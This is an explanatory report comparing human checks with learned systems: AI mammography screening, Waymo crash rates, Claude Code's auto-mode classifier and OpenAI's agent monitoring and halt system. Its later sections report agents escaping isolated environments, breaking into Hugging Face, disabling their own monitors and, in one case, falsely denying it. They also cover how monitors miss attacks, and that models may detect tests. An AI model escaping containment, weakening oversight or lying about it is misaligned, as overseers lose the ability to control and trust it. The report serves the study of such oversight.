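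Accident reports are much better at showing that a failure can happen than at showing how often it does. One grounding was enough to prove that the *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm couldn't detect a receiver that had switched to dead reckoning. To estimate how often crews and monitors miss faults, researchers would also need records of the faults they caught. Alarm logs could supply some of these, but they would bias the comparison towards the monitors, because a monitor that catches a fault leaves an entry, whereas an oiler who smells hot oil and tightens a joint may leave no record.

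## Trials of learned systems that took over a human check

Breast screening programmes store every scan and every reader's decision, and cancer registries later show which of the cleared women turned out to have cancer. Researchers can therefore count catches as well as misses, which accident investigators lack the records to do. Crash reports and mileage allow a similar but rougher count for driverless cars. In both fields, learned systems that make mistakes have taken over work people used to do, and so far the results are mostly better than the human ones.

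*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors spot disease comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, because researchers have tested AI for both in randomised trials.

### How the Swedish trial replaced the second reader

In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The second reader finds roughly one more cancer for every 2,300 women. Even with two readers, Germany's programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

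The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could do most of the second reader's work. It ran at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure:

1. After each scan, a computer assigned the woman at random to AI-supported reading or to two radiologists without AI.
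2. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave the scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations.
3. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
4. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas, after first reading the scan without them.
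5. They had instructions to recall any woman whose scan was in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was obviously false.

A person still read every scan and made the decision. The software removed the second reader from about 92% of scans in the AI group. It failed to process a scan 342 times, and each time the scan went to two radiologists, which is a sensible failsafe.

The second reader in this region normally sees the first reader's verdict, so the check that the software replaced was not fully independent. The same 16 radiologists read scans from both groups, rolling a die before each session to choose the group.

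The researchers also set a safety limit that allowed them to stop the trial if the AI group's detection rate fell to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. After 80,000 women the rate was 6.1, so they continued.

### Fewer readings and more cancers

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported what the radiologists found among all 105,934 women in the trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, added what they had missed:

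| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms.

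The main test was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. This rate is the closest available measure of missed cancers, although some interval cancers grew too fast or were too faint for anyone to have seen. The researchers had decided beforehand that the AI group could have at most 20% more interval cancers than the other group. It had 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end was just under the 20% limit, so the AI group passed, but the result doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. An 18% increase would mean about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women with AI-supported reading.

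The improvement in the share of cancers found is harder to interpret. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Adding the cancers found at screening gives 420 known cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, though randomisation should have made the true numbers about equal. The AI group's radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers in the next two years. Some of the difference may be chance, and the rest would be cancers that would have surfaced after those two years or never harmed anyone.

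The share of cancers found counts every additional cancer as a success, even a trivial one, so it may overstate the AI's benefit. The interval cancer rate doesn't have this problem. But most of the 76 additional cancers don't look trivial, since 53 were invasive and the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer didn't increase. Results from the next round of screening should show how many were worth finding early.

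Radiologists in the AI group did worse on one type of cancer, finding 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be subtle on a mammogram, compared with 40 in the other group. The difference could easily be chance, and an earlier study of the software didn't suggest a weakness with this type. If it were real, it would be the same problem as a monitor that catches more faults overall but misses a kind that human watchkeepers used to notice.

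### Screening outside the trial

Studies elsewhere have mostly agreed, although none of those below was randomised. Hernström and colleagues cite two that compared reading with AI against double reading without it. AI supported a single reader in the Swedish study and was used alongside double reading in the Hungarian one. It increased detection by 4% to 5%, much less than in MASAI. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the increase was larger in MASAI because its radiologists saw the AI's scores and marks while reading, or because the software was different.

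*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers Germany's later use of AI in ordinary screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that radiologists there found about 18% more cancers with AI support, and that women recalled with AI support were about 20% more likely to have cancer than those recalled without it. The panel also cites a study elsewhere in which detection rose by 17% while reading fell by 34% and false positives by 32%. Without randomisation, differences between the women or the radiologists could explain part of these gains. Still, the results make it less likely that MASAI succeeded only because of conditions at its one reading centre, where most of the radiologists were highly experienced.

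### When the software is wrong

Earlier research had raised concerns that radiologists would follow bad advice. According to Lång and colleagues, an older generation of software that also marked suspicious areas on mammograms increased false positives and costs, and its use in screening ultimately couldn't be justified. In one study, detection of non-invasive cancers rose by about a third after the software was introduced, without a similar rise in invasive ones.

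The radiologists in MASAI often overruled the software. It placed 655 scans in the extra-high-risk category, where the instruction was to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously false, but the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, they recalled 189 from this category, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling everyone the software gave a score of 10 would have more than tripled the recall rate, so the radiologists' judgement kept false positives down. The figures don't show whether any of the women they chose not to recall later developed cancer.

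A low score on a scan that shows cancer is the more dangerous error, because only one radiologist looks at the scan and the low score suggests there is nothing to find. Radiologists caught some of these cancers. Among the first 80,000 women, 36 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group had scores below 10, including six with scores of 7 or less. But nobody planted misleading scores to test how often radiologists would accept them, so the trial can't show how many such cancers a radiologist saw and dismissed.

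Conditions for vigilance are poor because radiologists had to read about 5,000 scans with scores of 1 to 7 to find one cancer, about a year's work for some of them. Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores, expecting this to make them less ready to recall women with low scores and more careful with high ones. This seems to have worked, but it means the single radiologist who reads a low-score scan is not an independent check on the score. Lång and colleagues also warn that over-reliance could grow once radiologists know the system is safe. During the trial, nearly all the radiologists were unaware of the early results.

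MASAI didn't test removing the last reader from scans with low scores, although its numbers make the case for doing so look strong. Scores of 1 to 7 accounted for about two-thirds of the readings in the AI group's first 40,000 women, but only six of its cancers. Without those six, the group would still have had 238, compared with 203 in the group with two readers. But if nobody read these scans and the software started to give cancers low scores, the errors would be discovered only through interval cancers, up to two years later. Lång and colleagues also point to unsettled legal and ethical questions about software that reads alone.

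### Driverless cars without a safety driver

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, carries passengers in several American cities in taxis with nobody at the wheel. The taxis therefore have no operator to catch the system's mistakes, as Uber's operator failed to do in 2018.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared these cars with human drivers in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. They used crash reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator, covering July 2021 to December 2024.

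These companies had to report almost any contact, whereas drivers often don't report even quite serious crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated cars from several companies. For each, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car hadn't been covered in expensive sensors. They counted 22% as reportable, including doubtful cases. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

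Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles. People in the same urban areas drove about 222 billion miles over roughly the same period. Both figures exclude motorways. In this table, a ratio of 1 means that Waymo crashed as often per mile as people did:

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Side impact or angle | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
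| Waymo struck from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Waymo struck the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Causing non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers'. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes. The intervals for pedestrians and cyclists are too wide to show whether Waymo did better than human drivers, since both range from a large improvement to a higher crash rate.

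Waymo's *Safety Impact*, the company's own regularly updated comparison with human drivers, covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The cars were in 9 crashes that injured cyclists, against 65 expected, and 7 that injured pedestrians, against 93 expected. Among crash types with a reliable estimate, rear-end crashes improved least, with 88 against 169 expected. That fits the IIHS finding that Waymo cars rarely hit the car in front but are still hit from behind fairly often.

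Both studies rely on mileage that Waymo reports itself. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this by comparing only the mix of crash types, so it can't show whether driverless cars crash less often. Its results are still consistent with the large reductions in junction and single-vehicle crashes that Waymo researchers found earlier.

These comparisons are between a driverless car and an ordinary human driver, like one between the imaginary ship's monitor and the old watch, so they don't measure the effect of removing the safety driver. A driverless Waymo could be much safer than a person and still crash more often than a Waymo with an attentive person at the wheel. Teoh and colleagues also counted 25 reportable crashes in supervised Waymo cars, but they couldn't calculate a rate because they had no mileage for supervised driving.

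### What the remote staff do

When the software in Waymo's cars encounters a confusing or unusual situation, it can still contact a remote worker, who supplies information about the scene. Waymo says this service has helped it expand safely.

The remote worker is like an engineer asleep in a cabin with an alarm by the bed. The worker doesn't watch the road continuously and depends on the software to detect when the car needs help. This works when a street is blocked, because the car can stop and wait. It doesn't help much if the software fails to detect a hazard or if there are only two seconds to react.

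The crash rates therefore describe the software and its remote staff together. Another company with the same software but fewer remote staff might have higher crash rates. The federal crash data wouldn't show why, because they don't distinguish advising a car from driving it remotely.

### Is the human benchmark fair?

The IIHS result depends heavily on which crashes are counted. Teoh and colleagues judged 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes too minor to be reported to the police. Counting all 372 would make Waymo's rate nearly twice the human one. The two rates would be equal if about 45% of the excluded crashes were reportable. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked at the crashes they had judged too minor across all companies and found that the police had been involved in 16% of them. Adding back that share of Waymo's excluded crashes would still leave its rate about 44% below the human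 rate.

The human benchmark also depends on location. Teoh and colleagues' San Francisco figures include Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo mostly drove in the city itself. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to the districts where its cars drive and adds an allowance for injuries that people don't report. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27.

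Waymo's reported 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco depends on using the higher figure for human drivers. Compared with the lower figure, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be only 47% lower. That comparison disadvantages Waymo, because its count includes slight injuries that many drivers wouldn't report. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but Waymo's rate is lower in both comparisons.

Some critics would prefer a stricter benchmark than the average human driver, because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues note that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo agrees that a comparison with sober drivers would be useful, but nobody knows how many miles sober drivers drive. The average is still the right benchmark for predicting what happens when driverless taxis replace ordinary driving, but not for a city choosing between driverless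 taxis and professional drivers with good records.

Waymo's cars are new, and newer cars crash less. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that accounted for this. Compared with people driving recent models, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. These reductions were only slightly smaller than those measured against all drivers, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

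Another complication is that nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. There were fewer people to injure, so the injury figures look better than the driving alone would justify. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflates have fallen by about as much, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. That is a good answer, because if empty seats explained most of the drop in injuries, airbag crashes would have fallen much less.

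### Too few miles to judge deaths

None of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were fatal. At the human rate in their data, an average driver would have about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and so about a one in three chance of having none. The absence of deaths is therefore very weak evidence.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven more than five times as far. At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over that distance. That is enough to detect a very large reduction, but not a moderate one. Researchers would need roughly 1.2 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting that Waymo had halved the rate. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it reports them together with serious injuries. It had about 3 crashes that caused death or serious injury, where its benchmark predicts 58.

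That is encouraging, because most things that prevent serious injuries should also prevent deaths. But a system could avoid nearly all ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people, such as failing to recognise someone lying in the road.

Adding up the miles also treats them as evidence about a single system, although Waymo has repeatedly changed its software and hardware. To avoid this problem, the Coast Guard prohibits unapproved changes to a ship's control logic after the acceptance tests. Waymo relies instead on its own safety review of each new version before release. If a new version had a serious defect, hundreds of millions of safe miles driven by older versions would do little to reveal it.

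### Why researchers could test these systems

Both systems do a task narrow enough to score. A radiologist decides whether to recall a woman for more tests, and a driver has to complete a trip without hitting anything. Driving is far more varied than reading scans, but researchers can count crashes without listing every situation a car might encounter. An engineer on watch also has to notice problems that nobody put on a list, and if the engineer misses one, there may be no record of it.

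The outcomes in both comparisons could also be checked independently of the software. A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and the registry eventually shows most of the important cancers that the readers missed. A collision is usually obvious. Neither comparison would have been possible if the only way to discover a miss had been to run the same software again.

But a trial can take so long that its software is out of date when the results appear. MASAI enrolled its last woman in December 2022 and published its main result in January 2026, by which time a newer version of Transpara was available. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* tested both versions on past scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The figure for interval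 cancers hardly changed, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. So the update mainly improved the software on cancers that radiologists already caught. MASAI's researchers have kept their scans so that they can test new versions on them. This is much quicker than another trial, but old scans can't show how radiologists will respond to the new scores.

The trial needed a large number of cases. Only about 175 of the nearly 106,000 women had interval cancers, and even that was barely enough to meet a 20% margin. The imaginary ship, with ten faults a year, would take more than 17 years to have 175 faults, and far longer to accumulate 175 missed faults.

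One woman's cancer doesn't cause another's, so chance differences between patients average out in a trial, but software errors don't average out because the same program scores every scan. If the program couldn't detect one kind of tumour, it would give low scores to every woman who had it, and a larger trial would only measure that failure more precisely. Randomisation makes the comparison between groups fair, but it doesn't protect against a change that affects every future patient, such as a new X-ray machine that the software handles badly.

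The comparison with people was strongest where the researchers set up the human comparison group themselves. Both groups in MASAI had the same hospitals, radiologists and kinds of patient, so few people have disputed the baseline. Waymo's human baseline comes from police records made for another purpose, and most of the dispute is about how to correct them. A company could in principle assign trips at random to driverless cars and human taxi drivers, but it would need an enormous number of trips to compare serious crashes.

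Finally, tumours and other drivers do not learn how to evade the software. A miss rate measured on last year's scans is a reasonable guide to next year's as long as the patients and equipment stay similar. It would be a much poorer guide if what is being monitored could learn which scans receive only one reader.

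## Automated monitors that watch AI agents

Companies that run AI agents now use other software to check them, but an agent can sometimes interfere with the check. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic also offered an optional auto mode, in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, makes most of those decisions. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions.

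### What users did with the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. People who click "approve" all day tend to stop reading the requests closely.

A high approval rate doesn't prove people are careless. If 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected exactly those requests would approve 99.9%. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so they do read some of what it shows them.

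Users' settings are better evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic says this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% of users allowed any command at all, and another 43% had rules that allowed nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with every prompt switched off. Ships' crews dealt with nuisance alarms in much the same way. These figures combine all users, so they show supervision loosening across the user base but not how one person's supervision changes with experience.

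For many users, then, the realistic alternative to auto mode is no check at all.

### How the classifier decides

Anthropic describes the following procedure:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them later.
2. Every other action goes to a fast first stage, in which a language model answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
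3. If the first stage flags the action, the model looks at the same information again and reasons step by step before it decides.
4. If the model still objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

The classifier has to check both whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. That job could have been somebody else's, so auto mode is designed to block this kind of guess.

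The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the commands' results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to mislead the classifier, and the results because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse when it could read both. Removing them makes it more independent than the Swedish radiologists, who saw the software's score before deciding. But without this text, the classifier sometimes can't determine where the agent got a piece of information, such as a job number that the user never mentioned.

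Agents can also delegate work to other agents. The second agent receives its instructions from the first as if they came from the user, so everything it does looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and checks the second agent's actions again before the results come back.

### Misses and needless stops per 10,000 actions

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code. The full classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude Code had attempted in real sessions, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out of the user's systems.

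Anthropic hasn't published the share of actions that are harmful, and the number of misses depends on it. This table applies the 17% and 0.4% rates to 10,000 checked actions under three assumed shares:

| Assumed share of harmful actions | Harmful actions | Expected misses | Needless stops | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.17 | 40 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
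| 1 in 100 | 100 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

Unless harmful actions are fairly common, most stops are unnecessary, as in the earlier calculation for rare events. But nobody has to investigate these 40 stops, because the agent usually tries another route. False alarms are therefore much less disruptive here than when they wake an engineer asleep in a cabin.

The second stage keeps the number of stops down. The first stage alone would needlessly stop about 850 of 10,000 harmless actions and miss 6.6% of the harmful ones. The second stage clears about 95% of those false alarms but also releases about a ninth of the harmful actions that the first stage caught. The extra reasoning evidently makes the two stages differ a good deal on harmless actions, even though they use the same model and the same information, which might have led them to make the same mistakes.

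The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate, because nine misses in 52 actions are compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 30%. The 52 actions also aren't a random sample. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude harmful actions that everybody overlooked, which may also be harder for the classifier to catch. The false-alarm rate is less uncertain, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 actions include those that normally skip the classifier. If they do, the rate per checked action is above 0.4%.

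In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had switched off the prompts, but arguably worse for those who read each one carefully.

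### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

Few people seem to read each one carefully. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research company and had them work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The figures that Anthropic published give the following breakdown:

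| | Tester rejected it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Mackworth's watchers also got worse over time, though they caught most of the signals at first.

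The table also shows how little a person would add to the classifier. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, or about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that it blocked. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, both would have let through about 100 commands, but they let through 110. Keeping the prompt as well as the classifier would have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110, and it would have interrupted the user all day.

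This is strong evidence against routine approval by people in the middle of other work, but much weaker evidence about a specialist who reviews a few important actions or a developer whose own files are at stake. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

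### Attacks and live sessions

Two outside companies have tested auto mode with deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen, and the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in normal use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

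The other company, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with auto mode off, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The tests give better evidence about monitoring for a more vulnerable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on, so the reviewer prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

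Anthropic also compared live sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

That is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence. Anthropic hasn't published how many sessions of each kind its system flagged. If it flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage would fall without any reduction in harm. Users also chose their own mode, so people with riskier work may have preferred to approve each action. Because the grader was also a language model, it could miss the same harmful actions that the classifier missed.

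Anthropic also cites a figure from real use as evidence that the classifier is useful. At Gusto, a company that adopted auto mode, about 10% of sessions included at least one block. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless checked actions would have about a 10% chance of a block. The figure is therefore not evidence that auto mode catches dangerous actions unless someone also checks which blocks were right.

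### Monitoring inside OpenAI

AI companies also monitor agents during training and testing, when the models may be more capable than anything on sale and have fewer safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its internal cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, notes that OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors during those tests.

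OpenAI then extended its monitoring. By late October it covered every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, a very capable OpenAI model. It also covered all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) divides the system into four automated layers, followed by a human response:

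- Activation probes, which are small classifiers, look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity.
- A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
- An investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run its own code to examine the evidence.
- For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the agent's record with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

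The probes use little enough compute to run all the time, and OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, which causes more false alarms. OpenAI is still evaluating whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it doesn't rely on them alone. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag also goes to the reviewing model. This sampling is a sound way to estimate how much the probes miss, although it finds only what the reviewing model can recognise. Internal Codex use and the most advanced training runs bypass the probes and go straight to the reviewing model, which checks them at the end of each turn.

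People therefore see only the cases that several layers of software pass on. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that a highest-priority alert pages the company's safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. This rule favours stopping when in doubt, whereas a ship's master often has good reasons to keep going while an alarm is sounding.

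OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. The company hasn't said what share of its total computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so outsiders can't work out how much computing power the monitoring uses in total or how much activity goes unchecked.

### Single steps and whole sessions

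A monitor that judges one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over many actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, designed to work alone for long periods, that persisted at restrictions where earlier models would have given up. In one test, it was told to post results only to an internal chat channel, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment and published them on a public website. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm is false.

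OpenAI tested the new monitor by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more than before and that every miss was of low severity, but gives no rates. One of the misses was a command to shut down every process that the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command happened to time out before it ran, so it would be more prudent to grade the miss by what the command could have done.

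The replays are also imperfect copies, since the model doesn't always repeat the same actions. This applies to OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident too. In that replay, the expanded monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face in the original incident. Diario TI points out that OpenAI ran this test itself and that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI also improved the system after the incident, knowing what had happened, so the replay is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new kind of escape.

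OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) distinguishes fixed tests from monitoring in real use and discusses whether models can recognise that they are in a test. If they can, a monitor's results on staged misbehaviour may not reliably predict its results on real misbehaviour.

### Two and a half hours to stop a run

In September 2026, a model in a training run found a route to the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to The Tribune. But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, which OpenAI said led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. As on the *Everest*, the failure came after the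 equipment had detected the problem in good time.

OpenAI responded with a central halt system. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each research job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with the halt system whether that job may continue. After someone cancels a job, the model stops producing output for it once stored permissions expire, which accounts for the 35 seconds. The halt doesn't depend on the job's own code obeying an order to stop, so a fault in that code can't defeat it.

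Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that a monitoring system can send the stop request without waiting for a person, and that if the halt system fails, it refuses all requests. Few ships could adopt this failsafe, because a stopped ship may drift onto rocks, while an interrupted research job loses time and money. However, programs that the model has already started may keep running after its output stops, so a deletion under way could still finish.

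The 35 seconds also start only when a person or monitor decides to stop the job. If the reviewer in September had had this system and decided at once, the run would still have ended about 19 minutes after the breach, because detecting the problem and opening the alert took nearly all of that time. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published how often the system has ended jobs or how many of those stops followed false alarms. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether staff will come to trust the automatic stops or look for ways around them.

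OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, combines monitoring and halting with training for good behaviour, isolated environments and safeguards that block actions. When a monitor misses something, harm therefore follows only if the other layers fail too, though the September model had already got past one of them.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on 21 July 2026, before changes that were then in progress.

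In October, OpenAI disclosed two live cases in which its agents had weakened their monitoring. They happened on 3 and 6 October, during ordinary programming work for employees, and neither breached an outside system, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. In the second case, the user asked the agent whether it had removed the monitor, and it falsely said it hadn't.

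Neither case received the top severity rating, the only one that immediately pages OpenAI's security team, and neither run stopped automatically, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). The two cases reveal a weakness that ships' alarms don't have. A crew may silence an oil pump's alarm, but the pump itself can't. An agent that writes software, however, can change the software that monitors it, even when it is working on something else and nobody has asked it to.

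OpenAI requires an automatic reviewer for all internal Codex use and has since updated it to block attempts to disable monitoring. The company also plans to require a safety case (a written argument backed by evidence) for the monitoring of every category of work, and to automatically end any job that doesn't meet this requirement.

OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet for what the agents did. It plans experiments to find out whether they failed to understand why the monitoring mattered or tend to evade it. If they failed to understand, monitoring would lapse more or less at random, mostly during harmless work. A tendency to evade it would be much worse, because the monitor might be missing precisely when an agent was doing something harmful, and a miss rate measured while the monitor was running would greatly understate the risk.

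## Whether the case for unattended engine rooms carries over to learned AI systems

A company that lets its AI agents work without a person approving each step relies on much the same argument as a shipowner who leaves an engine room unattended. US regulators accept the shipowner's argument only under certain conditions. The table compares seven of these conditions and adds an eighth, which the ship rules omit because every engine meets it.

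| Condition | On a ship | For an AI agent | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification of faults | The owner lists plausible failures and how the crew would detect them | Possible for a narrow action such as a payment, but not for everything a general agent might do | Fails, except for narrow tasks |
| Known failsafe state | A burner valve closes, or a propeller holds its setting | Stopping is usually safe if the company can undo half-finished work | Could be made to hold |
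| Independence | Alarms and controls each work when the other fails | Separate computers and permissions are possible, but similar models share errors | Could be made to hold for equipment, only partly for errors |
| Logic frozen after testing | No changes without approval | A company can keep one model version, but new instructions still change what it does | Could be made to hold in part |
| Reliability shown in a trial | Typically six months with a full crew | Common errors show up fast, rare disasters don't | Holds for common errors |
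| Time to respond | Must cover detection, response and working the controls | Agents act in seconds, but software can delay an action | Could be made to hold |
| Staffing restored if reliability falls | The Coast Guard can change the crew | Approvals can return if somebody is still able to give them | Could be made to hold |
| Monitoring doesn't change behaviour | True of any engine | Some models can tell a test from real use | Fails as an assumption |

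Whether an agent meets these conditions depends largely on what the company lets it do. An agent that can only tidy one folder meets nearly all of them, while one that can act freely across the company's systems meets few.

### What a company can arrange

Stopping is easier for an office agent than for a ship, because most office work can wait. Stopping partway through a task can still do harm. An agent that stops after deleting an old database and before writing the new one, for example, leaves the company worse off than if it had never started. Programmers have long dealt with this by grouping the steps so that either all of them take effect or none do.

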